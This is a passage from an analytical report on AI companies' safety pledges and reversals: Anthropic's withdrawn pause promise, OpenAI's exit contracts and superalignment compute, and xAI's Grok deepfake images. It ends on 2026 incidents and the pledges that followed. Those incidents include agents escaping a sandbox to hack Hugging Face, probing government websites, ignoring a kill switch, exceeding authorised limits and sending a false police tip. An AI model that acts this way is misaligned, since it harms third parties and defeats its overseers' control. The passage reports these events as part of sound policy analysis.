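Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted the company's judgement. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work for years if it declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, because it knew no quick way to protect the weights from the most capable state hackers. He says this created enormous pressure to decide that the models were still below the threshold, or that the safeguards were good enough. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

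The second argument is more convincing, because it describes something he saw and is awkward for his employer. It also fits the theory of detection avoidance, in which a harsher penalty gives people more reason to hide an offence. Here the company had set the penalty for itself, and the same people decided whether it applied. Instead of removing the penalty, Anthropic could have let somebody outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that no established organisation does this work. Williams and Freund reply that it could encourage somebody to set one up by committing to use it.

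Nobody can test the argument against pausing alone unless a company pauses, and any company can use it. Each of the leading developers could say that it is more careful than the others and so must not fall behind. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the problem is real, but they argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

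### People who relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had scolded a sceptic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He now says he meant only that the policy's thresholds were clear, not that they would never change.

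Critics say the promise helped Anthropic recruit staff and win over people who feared AI. One critic, Ruben Bloom, said employees had first reassured him that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI, and that after it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression of being bound, but says he has seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of it.

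Williams and Freund note that frameworks like Anthropic's scaling policy served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. None of those laws requires a company to keep an earlier promise to pause. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding on how the company uses its models internally.

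Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word. Thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change early rather than when a model was about to cross the threshold, but he expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

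### Whether a conditional promise would have been more honest

Anthropic could have made a conditional promise in 2023. The template that Karnofsky and METR were then developing allowed a company to continue if others were racing ahead, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic chose stronger wording. Outsiders can't tell whether its leaders already doubted that they would pause alone, which would make the wording misleading from the start, or meant it and later changed their minds, which would make it honest but unwise. By October 2024, though, Anthropic had written down a much wider exception, and from then on it could have put the condition in the first paragraph.

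The invented dye works in the opening example broke its promise to clean its waste water because, with a rival undercutting its prices, keeping the promise would have cost 300 and breaking it only 200. If the rival cleaned its water too, keeping the promise might cost, say, only 40. The firm would then keep a promise to clean its water if its rival did, because 40 is less than 200. But if the rival has made the same conditional promise, each firm can wait forever for the other to start without breaking its word.

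A conditional promise is therefore more believable but may never take effect. Applying it also requires knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its new conditions apply. Williams and Freund see another risk in the old exception, which gave Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little to the danger even if it was adding a lot. They conclude that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and then using the exception.

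Anthropic would probably have built the level 3 protections even if it had promised less. It built them at a reasonable cost while competing at full speed, and the fear of missing a public target seems to have been enough motivation. The stronger wording mainly earned Anthropic trust that it later lost.

### A delay without a promise

Anthropic later slowed down anyway. In April 2026 it added a line to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) saying it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy did not require it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model to improve security and had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced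 AI models to improve safety*, describes a different step, a pause in the general release of new models.

Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay weakens the claim that a company can't realistically slow down alone, but it does not contradict Karnofsky, who had objected to promising a pause in advance, not to pausing itself. Thezvi had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a serious sacrifice to pause for an extended period, and six weeks may not be long enough to count. The delay also followed months of public calls to slow down, and Anthropic had already filed to go public, so it had reasons to look careful apart from any concern about safety.

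### Similar clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk was still "critical". In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the other developer.

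In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold or take extra precautions, such as more precise tests, if the model reached a danger threshold before the protections were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But it defined a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A danger that other companies' models already posed might not count, so in practice this promise also depended on competitors.

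The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 safety index that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute's summary does not identify which companies weakened a pledge and which voided one, but the changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear in those companies' own documents.

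Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but much of the weakening appears to have come earlier. Anthropic introduced its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its framework conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. They may have copied one another, or each may have been responding to the same competition. The banks that left the climate alliance also left one after another, and they were all under the same pressure.

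### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise seemed easier to check than most safety pledges because it included a number. OpenAI used the announcement to recruit researchers, for whom computing power matters a great deal.

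The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* magazine reported soon afterwards, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent.

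OpenAI's pledge to give the team a fifth of its computing power could be read in two ways. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have owed the team 20 units, or five a year. If its total supply had tripled by the second year, that year's five units would have been less than 2 per cent of it. The pledge could also have meant a fifth of everything OpenAI had at any time. OpenAI did not publish what the team received, so outsiders could not check the pledge on either reading.

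That August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This was a different promise, because safety efforts could include work OpenAI needed to do anyway to sell its products, such as testing a product before launch or training a chatbot to refuse rude requests. The team had been studying a problem that might not affect sales for years.

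The pledge probably had some effect. The team published research and gave grants to outsiders before it closed, and OpenAI might not have created it without its leaders' conviction. But judging by the reports and Leike's statement, the team very likely did not get what OpenAI had promised.

### Google's ban on weapons work

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that it stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

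These principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, although it also said it lacked some of the necessary security approvals. Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir took on much of the work. The protest changed Google's decisions but probably did little to limit the Pentagon.

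The pledge was narrower than many of the protesters wanted. Google had said from the start that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. Cloud computing is not itself a weapon, but a military can use it for many purposes, and outsiders can't see which ones.

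On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had promised not to build, and it now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights instead. Two senior executives defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Three competitors had already relaxed their own restrictions: OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use, Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic had begun supplying Claude to those agencies through Palantir.

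Google's employees had also lost much of their power. In 2018, when the company feared losing engineers, it gave way to their protests. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Similarly, in the American workplace inspections, publicity improved safety only where unions were strong.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Two days after Anthropic withdrew its pause promise, it took a considerable risk by refusing the Pentagon's demand to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to control such weapons, though he didn't reject them in principle.

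On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. This threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors, and the company sued. A judge in California put the measures on hold in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

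The contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic had said earlier that month that its annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. The supply-chain label was a much greater threat because many large companies also work for the military. Anthropic gained customers from the dispute, as the surge in Claude downloads showed, but it could not have counted on that when it refused.

The refusal is good evidence that the two limits were not only public relations. They predated the dispute, and Anthropic kept them when giving way would have been easier. But they were easier to keep than the pause promise, because Anthropic had to refuse only two clearly described uses and could do so without giving up its other business or slowing its research. Thezvi, who criticised the change to the scaling policy, gave Anthropic credit for the refusal and said he trusted a stand a company takes now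 more than one it says it will take later.

Anthropic could still do a lot of other military work within the limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The reported link doesn't establish what Claude contributed, and secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to find out. But such an attack would breach neither limit if a human approved every step.

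## Reversals after public outcry at OpenAI and xAI

Public criticism has sometimes led AI companies to reverse something they had done or announced. In 2024 OpenAI dropped contracts that stopped former staff from criticising it, and in 2025 it gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. In 2026 xAI limited the sexualised images that its chatbot, Grok, would make of real people. The first reversal took six days, the second took months, and the third was still incomplete at the end of the year.

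### OpenAI's exit contracts

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees (main passage quoted in Willison 2024). The exit agreement barred them from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Vox thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Start-up staff often accept a lower salary in return for equity, as Business Insider explained, and an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

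Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes him as saying, "I did not know this was happening and I should have."

On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the provision. He had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, which gave that company sweeping power over what former employees owned. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had also signed some of the terms. One letter with Kwon's signature, quoted by Hasnain, told departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep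 their equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. Altman may have been telling the truth, since a chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause. Kwon's letter was much plainer than those papers, but he told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May, when it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork. It also released most of the people who had already signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

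No regulator had publicly threatened OpenAI over the contracts. The pressure came from the press and from the people who leaked the documents, and OpenAI may also have worried about losing recruits. Kwon's account implies that the company might have changed the paperwork for future leavers even without an outcry. It seems less likely that it would also have written to former employees to tell them they were free to criticise it.

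The contracts were a form of concealment because they silenced the people best placed to report on OpenAI's conduct. They also banned former staff from mentioning the agreement, so outsiders who heard no complaints could not tell whether former staff were content or had signed away the right to complain. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, said the day after the reversal that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, had given up his equity so that he could speak. The Soviet weapons programme also depended on insiders' silence, though OpenAI's staff risked losing money rather than going to prison.

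OpenAI did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Staff also still had confidentiality duties. When current and former employees published an open letter about AI risks that June, it contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their remaining agreements might be the reason. A company can reasonably protect trade secrets such as a new product's design, but the same confidentiality clause may also cover a failed safety test.

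The reversal required little of OpenAI. The company said it had never taken anyone's equity, so it was giving up a threat rather than money, and it did not have to change or delay any product. The reversal was also easy to verify. Former employees received the message themselves and could show it to a journalist or test it by criticising the company in public, as Hilton did, and people who leave later can check their own paperwork.

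### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to attract investors. The nonprofit controlled this arm, which capped the profit each investor could take. In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

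State attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, had authority over the plan because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit, and California's, Rob Bonta, had it because OpenAI is based in his state. Either could have sued to stop the conversion. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out.

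Objections grew the following spring. Twelve former employees filed a brief in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In April 2025, more than thirty people, including several former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the two attorneys general to block the plan. They argued that OpenAI was legally bound to put its mission ahead of profit because the nonprofit controlled it, and that no payment to the nonprofit could make up for the loss of that control.

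On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge of the new corporation. Its chairman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's similar explanation makes her claim more credible, since officials like to claim successes. The former staff could not stop the plan themselves, so they took their case to people who could, much as local campaigners in the boomerang pattern seek help from foreign governments. Jennings had opened her review six months before the April letter, so some bargaining would have happened without it.

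The negotiations continued until October 2025, when both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the final version. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps a safety committee that can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Bonta put his terms in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which makes them firmer than a voluntary commitment.

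Critics still thought the public had lost something. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It had tried at least once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, but staff threatened to leave en masse and he returned within days. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept his seat. The episode supports Weissman's wider point that the nonprofit lacked real control, because the board had the legal power to replace the chief executive but could not make its decision last.

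The boards also overlap. The final terms require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the corporation's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange that. Most of the nonprofit's directors can therefore help run the corporation they supervise.

OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits. Under the old structure, any profit above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit, which now owns about 26 per cent of the corporation instead. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion in October 2025, and profits might never have reached the caps. But if advanced AI became as valuable as OpenAI's founders had imagined, the nonprofit would receive a much smaller share of the gains than it would have under the old rules.

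OpenAI therefore gave up the part of the plan that had caused the outcry and kept much of what investors wanted. Its commercial plans also went ahead. On the day Jennings announced her decision, Fortune (2025) reported new terms with Microsoft, a major shareholder, including that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. Outsiders can check who sits on OpenAI's two boards, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the safety committee would stop a profitable release, because they do not see what the committee asks for or what it lets through.

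### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI released image editing in Grok to all users in December 2025. On 31 December its owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and users of his social network X began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made separate estimates of the scale. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group's own estimate, reported in Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026), was about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

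Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On the day of the deadline, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This shut out most users, and X had card details for the rest. Henry Ajder, an expert on faked images, told Fortune (2026) that people could easily get round such checks with false details and temporary payment methods. Subscribers could still make the images, and the restriction gave other people a reason to subscribe.

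Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have a site blocked (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). British ministers said they would support a ban. Musk accused them of looking for "any excuse for censorship", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*, and an official at the US State Department warned Britain against a ban.

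Two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images with Grok on X where they are illegal. Ofcom (2026) called the first change "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had blocked Grok, restored access.

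The timing suggests that regulators mattered. So does the second restriction, which blocked images only in countries where they were illegal. A company responding mainly to moral criticism would have had little reason to limit the block that way. But users, victims and journalists were complaining in the same weeks, so nobody can cleanly separate their influence from the regulators'. Public anger also helps explain why the regulators moved so fast.

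### Testing the new limits

Journalists quickly tested whether the changes had worked. *The Guardian* found that Grok's separate app would still undress women in photographs and that users could post the results on X (Diciu, *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*).

In a larger test, described in *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often added that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. Between 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43, or 67 per cent. If Grok's compliance rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance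 about one time in ten, so these figures are weak evidence that it had improved. ChatGPT and rival models from Google and Meta refused every request, which shows that stricter safeguards were possible.

Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers. The limits had reduced public abuse, but similar abuse continued in private chats. This resembles the substitution found in studies of human rights abuses, though nobody has shown that private use rose as public use fell. When Reuters asked xAI about its findings, the company repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

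The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the network, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires for the largest platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, later found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk.

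The problem persisted in June, when *WIRED* found dozens of sexualised images of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the material disappeared after *WIRED* asked about it. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of which concerned Grok.

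Ofcom's pressure continued to produce changes. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said that gaps in British law had prevented it from investigating images made in the separate Grok app. But around the time the investigation opened, the company had agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing in the app as well. British reporters took part in the Reuters test that January, so either the block came later in the month or it often failed. The company later stopped users in Britain from making pornographic images in the app. Ofcom still had not decided whether X had broken the law. It also refused a freedom-of-information request about X's answers to its questions, citing an absolute legal exemption.

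In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accused X of making false or misleading statements about its new safeguards in January. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, part of the January announcement was public relations. The tests already show that the limits covered much less than many readers would have assumed.

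### Speed, cost and the threat of law

The table compares the three reversals. It counts time from the first major report or official action to the company's main concession.

| | Exit contracts | Nonprofit control | Grok images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to main concession | 6 days | About 7 months | About 2 weeks |
| Cost to the company | Very low | Moderate: investors got less control than planned | Moderate: limits on a feature it had used to attract users |
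| What outsiders could verify | Nearly all of it | The legal structure, but not how the nonprofit uses its powers | The product's answers, but not X's internal safeguards |
| Legal threat | None in public | Strong | Strong |
| What remained | Mutual and confidentiality agreements | Overlapping boards, no profit caps | Images in private chats and on Grok's website |

OpenAI changed its contracts without a public legal threat, so such a threat isn't always necessary. A likely reason is that releasing former staff from their contracts required OpenAI to give up almost nothing. Other events of the same week support this explanation. OpenAI faced the same critics and much of the same press coverage over Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, but it did not give his team the chips. It did withdraw a ChatGPT voice that Scarlett Johansson said resembled hers, which was also a small concession.

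Legal threats seem to matter more when a company has a lot to lose by conceding, but they work best when the official can block something the company needs. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and they could withhold that assurance until they were satisfied. X didn't need approval to keep Grok running. Regulators had to investigate before they could penalize it, and by early December 2026 neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision. A large fine that may come years later gives a company less reason to change than an objection that makes it unsafe to close a deal now. The countries that blocked Grok could put pressure on X immediately, but they lifted their blocks after X's announcement, before anyone had established how well the limits worked.

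Easy testing did not solve the problem at xAI either. Anyone could ask Grok for an image and record the result, and several newsrooms did. In the invented dye works example, a greater chance of exposure helped because exposure hurt the business. But xAI had marketed Grok as willing to answer questions that other AI systems refuse, so some of its customers may not have minded the bad press.

### Outcries that people forget

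Three prominent reversals are a biased sample of the results of public criticism, because people retell stories about companies backing down, while criticism that changes nothing soon drops out of the news. Suppose critics mount 100 campaigns against AI companies and ten succeed. If people remember nine of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half the campaigns they remember will have succeeded, although the true rate is one in ten.

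Earlier public criticism had failed to prevent the flood of Grok images. In August 2025, more than four months before it, a coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate Grok's new image tool. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*, the groups accused xAI of enabling people to make fake nude pictures of others without consent. EPIC (2025), one of the groups, said the tool did not yet offer its "spicy" mode for photographs that users uploaded. In their letter, the groups warned that lifting this limit would "unleash a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes". xAI still gave all its users image editing that December.

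Other failures are easy to find. Critics objected when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but Anthropic did not restore it. Some successes also go unnoticed, for example when a company quietly drops a plan because it expects an outcry. To estimate fairly how often criticism works, researchers would need to list criticisms as critics make them, before anyone knows which will succeed, and record what each company does over the following years.

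## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the pledges that followed

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Companies test the riskier ones in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in cyberattacks got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. METR and another group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's records, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

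By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents, according to Common Dreams (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted four at Anthropic. The table shows when the main incidents happened and when they became known. Dashes mark dates that Mascellino and Common Dreams, who mention most of these cases, do not give.

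| Company and target | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare website | — | — | By 30 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | 30 July |
| Meta | — | — | By 6 August |
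| Google | — | — | By 29 September |

OpenAI went public the day after it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. But it reached that conclusion a week after the attack ended, when the victim had already announced the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were getting out of the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, the delay came mainly from poor supervision. A company that doesn't watch its agents closely finds little to disclose, much like the organisations Meyer and Rowan described, which avoided inspections that might uncover problems.

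Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Its first incident happened in April, and it told the public nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It may have searched its records only because of what had happened at OpenAI, or it may have already known and found it easier to go public after a rival had received the worst of the publicity. Knowing when Anthropic found out would help settle this.

More disclosures followed, but they don't necessarily mean that agents were behaving worse, because companies that search harder will find more incidents. Common Dreams cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, an incident it could probably have kept quiet. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not on Common Dreams' list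 of companies that disclosed incidents, which may mean that it had none or that it didn't look for them.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first cut back on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported that it had paused this training for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August), Anthropic reported that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

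In late September, OpenAI, which had already stopped one training run after an incident, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, wrote that on 20 September an agent in training had got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* mentions an agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch". OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

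On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Outsiders can easily verify that a company has cancelled a release, but they mostly have to take its word that it has stopped training. The August pauses also did little to delay OpenAI's main product of the summer, GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

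### Why they stopped

The companies' own alarm explains most of the timing. OpenAI's September pause came within days of the chatbot incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in the company's own tests. The pauses also covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a gesture that interfered less with its research.

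In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the companies to slow their most advanced work so that safety could catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the term "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI. The companies would struggle to replace the signatories, and the letter came out before the August pauses, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

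The official investigations probably mattered less at first. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI in September, after the first pauses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. But Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the companies may have known about the investigation for some time.

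OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, whatever its critics thought, because a model that accesses other people's computers without permission is hard to sell to businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, some critics saw calls for a slowdown by the two companies' chief executives as an attempt to please investors before those sales and before November's elections.

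Public criticism on its own had achieved much less in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused training. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The 2023 letter warned of possible future harm, and most of its signatories worked outside the companies it addressed. In 2026 there was a victim, a detailed record of the attack and a large group of worried employees. Similarly, almost no brand would sign the Bangladesh safety agreement until Rana Plaza collapsed. The companies also gave up far less in 2026 than the 2023 letter had asked for, since they stopped only part of their work and the pauses of known length lasted weeks.

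Criticism probably did more to shape what the companies promised next. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have just fixed its sandbox quietly.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment and give its evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

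Outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also has to see how a company monitors its agents and responds when one misbehaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, hoped to do this work itself and so stood to gain from the argument, but the July attack supports it.

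The White House followed with a broader and looser promise. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

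1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical risks, and that keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

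The 308-word accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and no promise to tell victims or the public about an incident, although the incidents were the reason for the meeting. When Anthropic disclosed the false police tip ten days later, the White House told the Associated Press that notification was "not optional", but nothing in the four layers requires it.

Amodei's and Altman's promises were narrower and more demanding than the accord. An auditor under the accord could visit occasionally and read documents, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could look for problems nobody had written down.

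### What the evaluators received

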